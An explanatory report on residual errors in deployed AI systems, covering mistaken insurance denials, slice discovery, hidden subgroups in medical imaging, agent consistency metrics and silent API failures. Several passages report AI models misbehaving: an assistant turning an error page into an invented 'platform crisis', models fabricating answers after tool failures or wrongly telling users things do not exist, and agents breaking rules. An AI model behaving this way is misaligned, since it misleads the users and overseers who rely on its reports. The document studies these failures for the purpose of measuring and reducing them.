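# Residual errors in deployed AI systems: how they arise, who notices them and who is responsible

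## What is a residual error, and when does nobody own it?

A residual error is a wrong output or action that an AI system still produces in use after testing and improvement. For example, an insurance claims system makes a residual error when it denies payment for a treatment that the policy covers. Organisations test a system before putting it to use and fix many of the problems they find, but the system then handles new cases and gets some of them wrong.

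To call that denial wrong, someone has to check it against the ground truth, which is the correct answer for the case. Here the ground truth is whether the policy covered the treatment. The insurer does not have that answer when it decides (otherwise it would not need the system), and finding it afterwards takes work. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit of private insurers by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General, required coding experts to read the files of 500 denied requests and physicians to examine the medical records behind some of them.

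A silent failure produces no signal that a responsible person could act on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs, in which language models carry out scheduled jobs and send the results to the user. A logging bug put an error page into the material that a model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Every automatic test still passed, and the user received the analysis as a routine digest.

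An error is unowned when no person or team has both the duty and the authority to correct it. For example, a call-centre worker may recognise a mistaken denial but not be allowed to change it, while the engineers who could change it have no duty to read complaints. Unowned errors are not necessarily unnoticed, since a whole office can know about an error that nobody is responsible for fixing, and an error can go unnoticed even when a team is ready to fix it.

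### One wrong denial, step by step

A hypothetical insurer uses a system that decides 100,000 claims a month and was 97% accurate in testing. If that accuracy holds in use, about 3,000 decisions a month, or 100 a day, are wrong. These errors may be concentrated in a few rare kinds of claim, which the average would not show. Some are payments that the insurer did not owe, and the recipients seldom complain. The rest are denials of claims that it should have paid.

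One of these denials concerns physiotherapy after a knee operation. The policy covers it, and the clinic belongs to the insurer's network, but the system matches the clinic to the wrong entry in a database and treats it as an outsider. Full correction takes five steps:

1. Someone notices the error.
2. It reaches a person with authority over the claim.
3. That person decides the claim again.
4. The insurer puts the claimant right.
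5. Someone repairs the cause.

The claimant is the person most likely to notice an error, but a mistaken denial letter looks much like a correct one. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research group KFF, reports that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the US federal marketplace for health insurance, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or under 1%. At that rate, customers would appeal about nine of the invented insurer's 3,000 errors, even if all 3,000 were denials. This estimate is rough because KFF's figures cover claims processing of every kind, many denials are correct, and people presumably contest mistaken denials more often. Still, in a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent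 medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

If the claimant does telephone, the worker who answers can read out the reason for the denial and send an appeal form, and the complaint then sits in a call log. Software warnings can also sit in logs. In another of Wu's incidents, a component failed to find a file and ran without its filter for five days because nobody read the log line about the problem.

A reviewer with full authority may repeat the mistake by looking up the same database entry and drawing the same conclusion. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials in KFF's data, a share that includes both correct denials and repeated mistakes. The federal auditors also found that one insurer refused to pay $336 for radiation treatment of a tumour on the pancreas because its reviewer missed the approval already in the file. But when patients or doctors in the audit's sample appealed a mistaken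 refusal to approve treatment in advance, the insurers always reversed it.

Reversing a decision does not always undo the harm to the claimant. A patient with endometrial cancer in the same audit waited five weeks for a CT scan while the provider appealed. The physiotherapy patient may have given up the sessions, which a late payment would not replace.

Paying the claim also doesn't repair the cause. The database entry stays as it was, so the next patient of the same clinic gets the same letter. This part of the invented case is based on a real one, which the auditors numbered D444. An insurer meant its claims software to send claims from providers with more than one taxpayer number to a human. Because of a programming mistake, the software instead picked a wrong number itself, which made an in-network physical therapy provider appear to be out of network. The insurer discovered the fault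 only after the auditors asked for the file. It then paid the $108, reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests, and began work on an automated process to prevent a repeat.

Case D441 went through all five steps without an auditor's help. A provider disputed a $668 denial for radiation therapy and sent a screenshot of the approval. The insurer reversed the denial and updated the system, which had misread the dates the approval covered.

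An error can also get through four of the steps and stop before the last. Suppose the invented insurer's appeals staff have overturned forty denials from the one clinic. They know the pattern, but their duty is to decide appeals, and they cannot edit the database. The database team, which can edit it, never sees an appeal. The engineers who maintain the model find that it gave a sensible output for the data it received. All forty claimants get their money and the appeals figures look healthy, but the insurer still issues a forty-first denial. Everyone in the appeals office has noticed this failure, but nobody owns it. Theories of responsibility differ on who is then to blame.

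### Residual risk and technical debt

Safety engineers have long assumed that some danger remains after they have done their work. For medical devices, the main text is ISO 14971 (third edition, *Medical devices*, 2019), published by ISO, the international federation of standards bodies. It defines residual risk as the risk that remains after the manufacturer has put its protective measures in place, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A count of residual errors therefore doesn't measure residual risk. The audit's cases include a mistaken refusal of $50 for nursing care and the five-week delay to a cancer scan. Each counts as one error, though the harms at stake differ greatly.

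The standard does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers must set their own criteria, judge the remaining risk against them, disclose it, and keep collecting information once the device is in use. Whoever decides to use the device on a patient then has to weigh the remaining risk against the expected benefit. The manufacturer therefore owns the remaining risk from the start, and normally also bears the ultimate legal responsibility for meeting the regulations. In June 2026 ISO added guidance for devices that use machine learning, *Medical devices* (2026), but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI.

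In machine learning it is harder to say where one owner's job ends. The classic account is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by ten engineers at Google (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They borrowed the term "technical debt", which programmers use for the extra work that doing something quickly now creates later, and argued that learning systems are fast and cheap to build and launch but difficult and expensive to maintain. Maintenance is hard because a model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others, so a change to one input can alter the effect of the rest. The engineers called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

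The team that owns an input is often not the team that owns the model. Sculley and colleagues pointed out that even an improvement to the input can then do damage. Suppose a table of hospital prices has always run 10% low, and the insurer's model has learned to compensate. When the team in charge of the table corrects the prices, the model still adjusts for the old error and starts to misjudge claims. Both teams did their jobs properly, and neither has an obvious duty to deal with the result. The paper drew on experience with live systems and did not measure the costs, but its account of divided ownership closely fits the forty overturned denials.

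### Why the errors do not go to zero

Some inputs are so ambiguous that even careful people cannot settle on a right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on very simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers arranged the questions in groups of close variants and kept 251 groups in which at least three out of four people had solved the opening question. An audit then removed 115 of these groups because of ambiguous wording or images, wrong reference answers, faulty automatic grading, or variants that changed the task. Insurance claims contain handwritten notes and policy clauses that can be read two ways, so they are unlikely to be clearer than these questions.

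Models also fail on clear questions. On the groups that passed the audit, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then measured how often a model got a whole group right, with four tries at each of four related questions, and the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time. The other half came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others, so engineers have no fixed list of those errors to repair.

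Other errors come from cases that did not exist when the engineers ran their tests, such as a new treatment, a new billing code or a clinic that has changed its name. Rewording a familiar request can also cause an error. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by using other software) that fails when a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". They tested whether 15 models behaved consistently between runs, handled such small changes, and stated a level of confidence that matched their success. Over two years of new models, accuracy had risen a good deal, but these qualities had improved only slightly.

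Progress has been quicker on the simple questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got whole groups right 83.4% of the time. The later GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time, but it still failed on about one group in thirteen.

Each further reduction in errors tends to take more work than the one before. Engineers improve a system by studying its failures, and as failures become rare they must check more cases to find any. At 97% accuracy, 1,000 claims with known ground truth contain about 30 errors. At 99.9% they contain about one, so engineers must check about 30,000 claims to find 30. More computing power helps with some tasks more than others. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its whole-group score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on questions about images it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Sculley and colleagues thought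 that a tiny gain in accuracy was rarely worth a massive increase in complexity, since the added complexity also needs maintenance. At some point the insurer would probably do more good by spending money on the appeals office than on the model.

### The people before the system also made errors

A system's errors are not by themselves a reason to reject it, because the people and software it replaced made errors too. In the first week of June 2019, the 15 large insurers in the federal audit issued 160,378 payment denials. The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that the insurers should have paid 18% of these claims, about 29,000. It traced most of the mistakes in its sample to human error in manual review and to faults in claims software. The American Medical Association, a doctors' group, studied 2.4 million claims and put the average claims-processing error rate of large commercial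 insurers at 19.3% in 2011, according to a trade summary, Health Data Management's *AMA*.

These numbers are only loosely comparable with a 3% error rate, though they make it look low. The 18% is a share of denials, and insurers across the programme denied only 9.5% of payment requests in 2018. Together, the two figures suggest that mistaken denials made up about 1.7% of all requests. That leaves out mistaken payments, which the invented insurer's 3% includes. A fair test would run the old process and the new one on the same claims and count both kinds of mistake.

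It would also have to consider what kind of errors they are. A reviewer who overlooks a document affects one claim, whereas a software fault, as the auditors noted, keeps producing wrong denials until the insurer notices and fixes it. People and models also tend to make different mistakes. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, people were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. An insurer that replaces its reviewers with a model could therefore halve its errors and still wrongly deny claims that the reviewers would have got right. Its appeals staff would be used to the reviewers' mistakes rather than the model's.

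## Why does average accuracy say so little about failures in use?

The invented insurer's 97% accuracy is an average. Testers ran the system on claims whose correct decisions were already known, then divided the number it got right by the total. The insurer can use this average to estimate roughly how many errors the system will make in a month, provided that new claims resemble the tested ones. But the insurer cannot tell from it which claimants will get wrong decisions, how much harm they will suffer, or what kinds of failure were too rare to appear in the test.

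### Errors cluster in slices

Suppose that 95% of the claims are ordinary and the other 5% are unusual, perhaps because they involve a foreign hospital or a rarely used treatment. The system decides 98.5% of the ordinary claims correctly but only 68.5% of the unusual ones. In a month of 100,000 claims, the errors divide like this:

| Kind of claim | Claims | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95,000 | 98.5% | 1,425 |
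| Unusual | 5,000 | 68.5% | 1,575 |
| All | 100,000 | 97% | 3,000 |

Engineers use the word "slice" for a subset of cases that share a feature. Here the slice of unusual claims contains one claim in twenty but more than half of the errors. A person with an unusual claim is 21 times as likely to get a wrong decision as a person with an ordinary one.

Average accuracy can even rise while accuracy on unusual claims falls. If a new version of the system decided 99.5% of ordinary claims correctly but only 58.5% of unusual ones, monthly errors would fall from 3,000 to 2,550. The testers would report an improvement, although 500 more people with unusual claims would get a wrong decision each month.

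Models tend to do worse on rare cases because they learn from examples and have seen few of them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the evidence for language models. Training adjusts a model slightly with each piece of text, so a fact that appears in thousands of documents has far more influence than one that appears in three. Later adjustments for common material can also overwrite the rare fact. In one study the paper cites, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs. Models may also do well on bar exam questions and still invent answers about local statutes or lower-court procedures.

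### Hidden subgroups in medical images

An insurer that can recognise its unusual claims can measure them separately, but this is harder for a group of cases that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers types of tumour that look different and carry different risks, and a model can do badly on one type without much effect on its overall score.

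Their most striking example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by putting a tube called a chest drain into the patient's chest. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains so that the team could score the model separately on patients with and without them.

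The study measured the model's performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain (a tube used to treat the condition) and 0.77 for patients without one. The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a clue. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set came with a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected these easier cases. But patients with a drain are already being treated, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. A hospital that relied on the overall AUC when buying the model to find untreated patients would have overestimated how well it did so.

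Reading through errors in this way only works if the reader notices the pattern, so the team also listed the important subgroups in advance and labelled the test images accordingly. A model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% is a rough figure. Listing subgroups takes a lot of expert time, and it cannot reveal a subgroup that the experts did not think of.

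Finally, the researchers used software to search for subgroups. It clustered images that the model represented in similar ways and picked out clusters with high and low error rates. This worked well for collapsed lung, where 84% of the images in the low-error cluster showed a drain, against 17% in the high-error cluster. It worked much worse for X-rays of bones and joints. Metal implants make an abnormal image easy to recognise, but they were about equally common in both clusters. Across all the experiments, performance on important subgroups differed by up to 20%.

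### Do slice-finding tools help people?

Researchers have since built many programs that search for slices automatically. Such a program outputs a collection of examples, and a person still has to work out what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can do this.

The researchers trained a model to recognise objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli in everyday photographs. Two slice-finding programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced 40 groups of photos, called slices, on which the model often missed the object. For comparison, the researchers made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups and wrote down what kind of photo the model seemed to have trouble with, for example broccoli on a pizza. The researchers collected photos that matched each description and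 counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of that object in general. They found enough matching photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

Participants were right 73% of the time with Domino's slices, 49% with PlaneSpot's and 35% with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Participants also found the programs' slices easier to describe, but this ease did not indicate that their descriptions were correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos in a slice matched the participant's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two programs.

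This probably happens because the programs select for errors. A slice may show 20 photos of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong, even though it gets hundreds of similar photos right. Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three people looked at each one, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the programs' slices. The study was small and used one model, and specialists might do better with their own data than the students did with holiday photos. But an engineer who acts on such a description without checking it on further cases has a good chance of working on a problem that does not exist.

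Later work has made that check easier. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, looked at 20 popular projects on a website where developers share test results. Almost all the slices in them relied on existing labels or on features a short program could compute, such as the length of a text. The researchers built a tool, SemSlicer, in which a language model sorts cases by any criterion the user can put into words. A developer may suspect that a filter for abusive comments makes too many mistakes on comments about Muslims. A search for "Muslim" or "Islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but a language model can include them. The insurer could use a similar tool to collect claims in which the doctor's note contradicts the billing code, and measure its system's accuracy on them.

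Other researchers have tried to reduce the human labour. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which people label a limited number of errors and software uses the labels to find the rest of the group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks slices so that people look at the most informative ones first, since some slices contain only unrelated mistakes. Similarity among a slice's members is one factor that raises its rank. Given what Johnson and colleagues found, a high rank is a reason to investigate a slice but does not prove that the model does badly on all similar inputs.

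Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, also applied slice discovery to a larger medical collection, of 223,228 chest X-rays. They used a simplified version of Domino to examine a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups of test images defined by recorded features such as age, sex, race and the angle of the X-ray, but from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups that the software found.

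Part of that wider gap comes from the method, because the software used the model's own predictions when it formed the groups. The worst group consisted almost entirely of images that the model had called positive, so a doctor couldn't learn from it what kind of patient is at risk. A more useful group, with an accuracy of 76%, contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers retrained the model to do better on this group. On 200 test images with separate labels for pacemakers, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% for the pacemaker cases. This is a modest gain on a small sample, but the training required no pacemaker labels.

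Some of the groups had no explanation in the hospital's records, even though the records in this collection are unusually detailed. Many hospitals record much less. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, a method for finding subgroups when the information needed to define them is incomplete or missing.

### A change in the mix of cases

Even if the insurer has measured accuracy on a slice correctly, errors can rise unexpectedly when that slice grows. Suppose that a new law requires the insurer to cover more foreign treatment, and unusual claims rise from 5% to 10% of the total. If the model and its accuracy on each kind of claim stay the same, the system now makes 1,350 errors on ordinary claims and 3,150 on unusual ones. Total errors rise from 3,000 to 4,500 a month, and average accuracy falls from 97% to 95.5%.

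This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. The shift would be severe if the collapsed-lung model were used in an emergency department, where most patients have just arrived and have no drain yet. The model's AUC for patients without a drain was 0.77.

The insurer's calculation assumes that accuracy within each slice stays the same, which is optimistic because new cases can also be harder than old ones of the same kind. Badhe and colleagues note that language models often give outdated answers about events after their training data ends. Agents also depend on outside software, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that databases move, document formats change and other companies update their tools. They recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, ideally with deliberate changes to the environment. Between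 tests, the insurer has the harder problem of detecting the shift from claims whose correct answers it does not yet know.

### Errors differ in cost

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. The enlarged-heart model of Bissoto and colleagues had an accuracy of 87%. It was right for 94% of patients without the condition but detected only 47% of those who had it. These rates imply that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that always answered "no" would have had an accuracy of about 85% while missing every patient with the condition. In one of the discovered groups, which contained many men with a high body mass index, accuracy was 89%, but the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts.

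A similar problem can arise when the insurer adjusts its system. Suppose the 3,000 monthly errors are 2,000 mistaken payments and 1,000 mistaken denials. A stricter version makes 1,200 mistaken payments and 1,300 mistaken denials. Accuracy rises from 97% to 97.5%, but each month 300 more people are left without treatment or with a bill that the insurer should have paid.

Agents can cause a wider range of harm because they act on other systems. Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical agents that manage files, each with an accuracy of 80%. When the first fails, it puts a document in the wrong folder or misnames it. The second sometimes deletes documents permanently, and once it overwrites a configuration file that takes engineers hours to reconstruct. Few organisations would treat the two agents as equivalent, even though their accuracy is the same.

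The researchers therefore measured, besides accuracy, how often an agent broke a rule, such as the rule to check a customer's identity, and how serious the violations were. They kept these measurements out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% would look good in any average. In their tests, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Another language model judged the violations, so these results also contain some errors.

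### What a test without failures can show

Some failures are so rare that a test will probably miss them. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time, and that n tests are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

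Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. If the insurer runs 1,000 tests for a dangerous kind of error and finds none, the error may still occur in up to 0.3% of claims, which is 300 a month. The true number could also be zero, and the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, medical authors first discussed the rule in 1975, and it applies to subgroups as well as whole trials. The insurer can therefore apply it to unusual claims, which make up only about 50 of a random sample of 1,000. If all 50 come out right, the error rate on unusual claims could still be as high as about 6%. To lower that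 limit to 0.3%, the insurer would have to test 1,000 unusual claims and find no errors.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers from AI models. If a model gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 100, testers need 299 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and seven of the eight sets in the paper have at least that many. If the rate is one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set has 2,100. Testers using StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, would miss a failure of that frequency 73% of the time. The paper recommends that when a test finds no harmful answers, companies also publish the upper limit on the failure rate. For 520 prompts without a harmful answer, that limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

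The rule depends on assumptions that AI tests often violate. It assumes that the tests are independent, but ten rewordings of the same claim are not, so 1,000 prompts with much repetition provide less evidence than 1,000 independent ones. It also assumes that the tests resemble the cases in use. If they don't, the limit applies only to cases like those in the test.

Above all, the tester has to be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report that none occurred. Wu's personal assistant passed every automatic test on the day it sent out its invented "platform crisis". None of the tests checked for that kind of error, so running more of them would not have helped.

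### Passing once and passing every time

An agent may complete a task on Monday and fail the same task on Tuesday. Average accuracy does not separate this kind of unpredictability from a fixed set of tasks that the agent can never do. To study such differences, Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
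- Robustness is whether it still succeeds after a small change, such as a reworded request or a temporary software fault.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is whether it keeps to the rules and does little harm when it breaks them.

They measured consistency of outcomes with a simple formula. For each task, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's outcome consistency is the mean of these scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. (An early preprint of the paper had a mistake in this calculation, which the published version corrects.)

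Two agents can have the same average accuracy of 90% but fail in different ways. Agent A passes every task 90% of the time, while agent B always passes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Engineers can find B's failures by running each task once, and then either fix them or give those tasks to people. With A, a successful run does not show that the next run will succeed. Averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the pass rate on each task, gives a consistency score of 0.64 for A and 1 for B. A high score does not by itself show quality, because an agent that failed every task would also score 1.

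The researchers ran each task five times. With so few runs, an agent looks somewhat more consistent than it is. Agent A would pass all five runs of a task 59% of the time, which would give that task a perfect consistency score. On average, A would score about 0.71.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and dated from early 2024 to mid-2026. They worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers who want to change a booking or get a refund. Other researchers had already found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Measured accuracy was much higher on these than on the full set, so the faulty tasks had made the agents look worse than they were.

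To test robustness, the researchers gave the agents five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data and deliberately made some of the software tools fail. After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

None of the models was very consistent, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed it. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents recovered well from software faults, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

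Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they had become no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them is correct on average, but its confidence doesn't help its user choose which results to check. Predicting individual failures matters for any system that passes uncertain cases to a person.

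Rabanser and colleagues argue that all this is distinct from accuracy because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. They accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but note that real agents are far from perfect. The study's clearer limits are that it covers two sets of tasks, uses a single software setup for each, and includes no model newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and their contemporaries.

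On the simple questions in the newer study by Kelly and colleagues, even the best models did much worse on whole groups of related questions than on single tries. Among these models, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and GPT-6.2 Sol on 97.3%. With four tries at each question, Sol got at least one right for 98.4% of the questions and Astra for 97.9%, but Sol got all four right for only 95.8%, against 97.5% for Astra. Astra's errors, like agent B's, were nearly all on questions it never solved, while Sol more often solved a question on one try and failed it on another. Over whole groups of questions, the half-point difference grew to 5.5 points (92.4% for Astra against 86.9% for Sol), although the margins of error overlap.

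The failures were also narrow. In most of the groups where one of the 12 best models failed at all, that model failed only one of the four questions. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question received 78 wrong answers, and the other three received 11 in total. The four questions used the same logic, and auditors had checked that they were clear. A slice can therefore be as small as one version of a question, and testers are unlikely to have listed it in advance.

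### Small error rates add up over long tasks

An agent that handles a claim may have to open a letter, find the patient's policy, look up the clinic, compare dates and calculate a payment. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). With 99.9% accuracy per step, the figure is 95%. To match the insurer's 97% over 50 steps, the agent would need about 99.94% accuracy per step. A test of single steps can therefore be very misleading about how the agent will do on whole tasks.

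Independence is a strong assumption, and the data from Kelly and colleagues allow a partial check. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered a question correctly on all four tries 93.8% of the time. If its failures on related questions were independent, it would do so for all four questions in a group 77.4% of the time. The actual figure was 80.5%. For the 12 best models, the actual figure was 2 to 8 percentage points higher than independence would predict. Failures clustered slightly, so multiplying the rates gave a slightly low but useful estimate.

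Those questions were separate, but in a real task each step builds on the last, which can raise or lower the chance of success. An agent that notices a failed search can try again, in which case the error does no harm. An agent that looks up the wrong clinic and doesn't notice will apply the wrong prices and write the wrong letter, even if it performs each later step perfectly. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long sessions as an open research question. They also cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 became hostile or declared its love in some long conversations, leading Microsoft to limit their length. Until there are better models of how errors build up, the safest way to find out how often an agent completes a long task is to run the whole task many times.

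### When an average is informative

An average predicts the total number of errors well if the test cases are a recent random sample of real ones and the reference answers are correct. Suppose the insurer checks 1,000 randomly chosen claims from last month and finds that the system decided 97% of them correctly. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the insurer should expect between 1,900 and 4,100 errors a month, which is precise enough to decide how many people to hire for the appeals office. An average can also show which of two systems is better if both have decided the same claims and make similar kinds of errors.

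The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* do not meet the first of these conditions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, so the scores do not estimate how often people get wrong answers to everyday requests. The same models would presumably do better on a random sample of simple requests.

For an individual claimant, the average is a fair guide only if accuracy is similar across slices. To check this, the insurer has to test enough claims of each kind, and a random sample will not contain enough of the unusual ones. The margin of error on an accuracy of 68.5% is about 13 percentage points with 50 unusual claims and about 3 with 1,000. Once the insurer has reliable figures for each slice, it can also recalculate the average when the mix of claims changes. It could have predicted the fall to 95.5% once it knew that unusual claims would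 double, provided that accuracy within each slice stayed the same.

When some errors do more harm than others, the insurer needs separate counts of mistaken payments and mistaken denials, and preferably also of denials that delay urgent treatment. For an agent, testers should measure average accuracy over complete tasks and repeat each task to learn whether it fails every time or only sometimes. An average is of little use for a very rare and very harmful error, even when the test meets all these conditions. To show with 95% confidence that such an error affects fewer than one claim in 100,000, the insurer would need to check about 300,000 claims, all that it handles in three months, and find no cases.

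## How does a failure stay silent?

The invented insurer learns of a wrong decision only through a signal, such as an error code, an alert, a complaint or a later event that contradicts the decision. Often such a signal exists but gets lost before it reaches someone who can act on it.

### Gray failure in cloud computing

Engineers of cloud services described this problem before language models were in wide use. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) drew on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Such a service has many spare parts. One program, the observer, checks whether a component works, and another, the reactor, restarts it or replaces it with a spare if it does not. In a gray failure, the observer reports that a component is healthy while at least one of its users, which can be a person or another program, finds that it is not working properly.

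In one example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a software fault disrupted the network connection of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents. Azure monitored the machine through a "heartbeat", a regular message showing that it was running. The heartbeat kept arriving because it travelled through another program on the same physical computer and never used the faulty connection. Azure took no action until the customer reported the problem.

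| | Observer reports a healthy system | Observer reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| User sees no problem | Normal operation, or a fault too small to notice | Early warning or false alarm |
| User sees a problem | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, which the reactor can repair |

A gray failure can also make it unclear which team is responsible. At Azure, a virtual machine's disk sits in a separate storage cluster, so a storage fault can crash the machine and look like a fault in the machine itself. Huang and colleagues report that the teams sometimes blamed each other because none had clear evidence of the cause. Seven years later, in a conference talk also titled *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) still traced the major breakdowns in cloud services to faults of this kind.

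An AI system can fail its users even when its computers are working normally. The insurer's servers produce a mistaken denial as quickly as a correct one, so a monitor that tracks only speed and crashes shows no difference.

### The server reports success, but the content is wrong

Agents get much of their information by sending requests to other programs through an interface called an API. If a request goes through, the server normally returns the status code 200, which means success but does not guarantee that the server answered the agent's question.

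Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, give an example from a commercial database of people and their jobs. A search for the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people. The same search for "vice_president" found none, because the database does not use that term. Both replies had the success code 200, so an agent could easily conclude that these companies have no vice presidents. When the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the server ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search with no company size. A long list of people from the wrong companies is less likely to look suspicious than an empty result.

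The researchers sent 219 deliberately altered requests to services from 27 vendors. All 111 requests that broke a rule in a service's machine-readable description produced an error message. When the rule appeared only in a sentence written for human readers, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. They then gave language models ordinary tasks that required terms the documentation did not fully list. The models noticed the resulting failure in 12% of cases, and in 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it did. Several of the researchers work for the company whose platform they used to reach the vendors. They also chose tasks likely to cause trouble, so these percentages do not measure how often agents fail in normal use.

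In a separate test of 15 public research databases, 11 silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake, and one returned a count 691 times too large. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) then tested agents on a simulated catalogue that returned wrong counts. Seven models with downloadable weights passed on a wrong count in 74% of runs on average, and three newer OpenAI models did so in 59% to 89%. Warning the seven models that the count had failed a check lowered their average only to 70%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models, mostly heeded the warning. A warning that goes only to the model may therefore never reach the user.

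An explicit error report can make a model much less likely to fabricate after a tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash requested information from a tool that never supplied a usable answer. When the tool reported an error, the model never invented an answer or a false reason for withholding one. When the tool reported "ok" but had blacked out the value, the model did one or the other 45% of the time. The tools were simulated and the model is old, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems.

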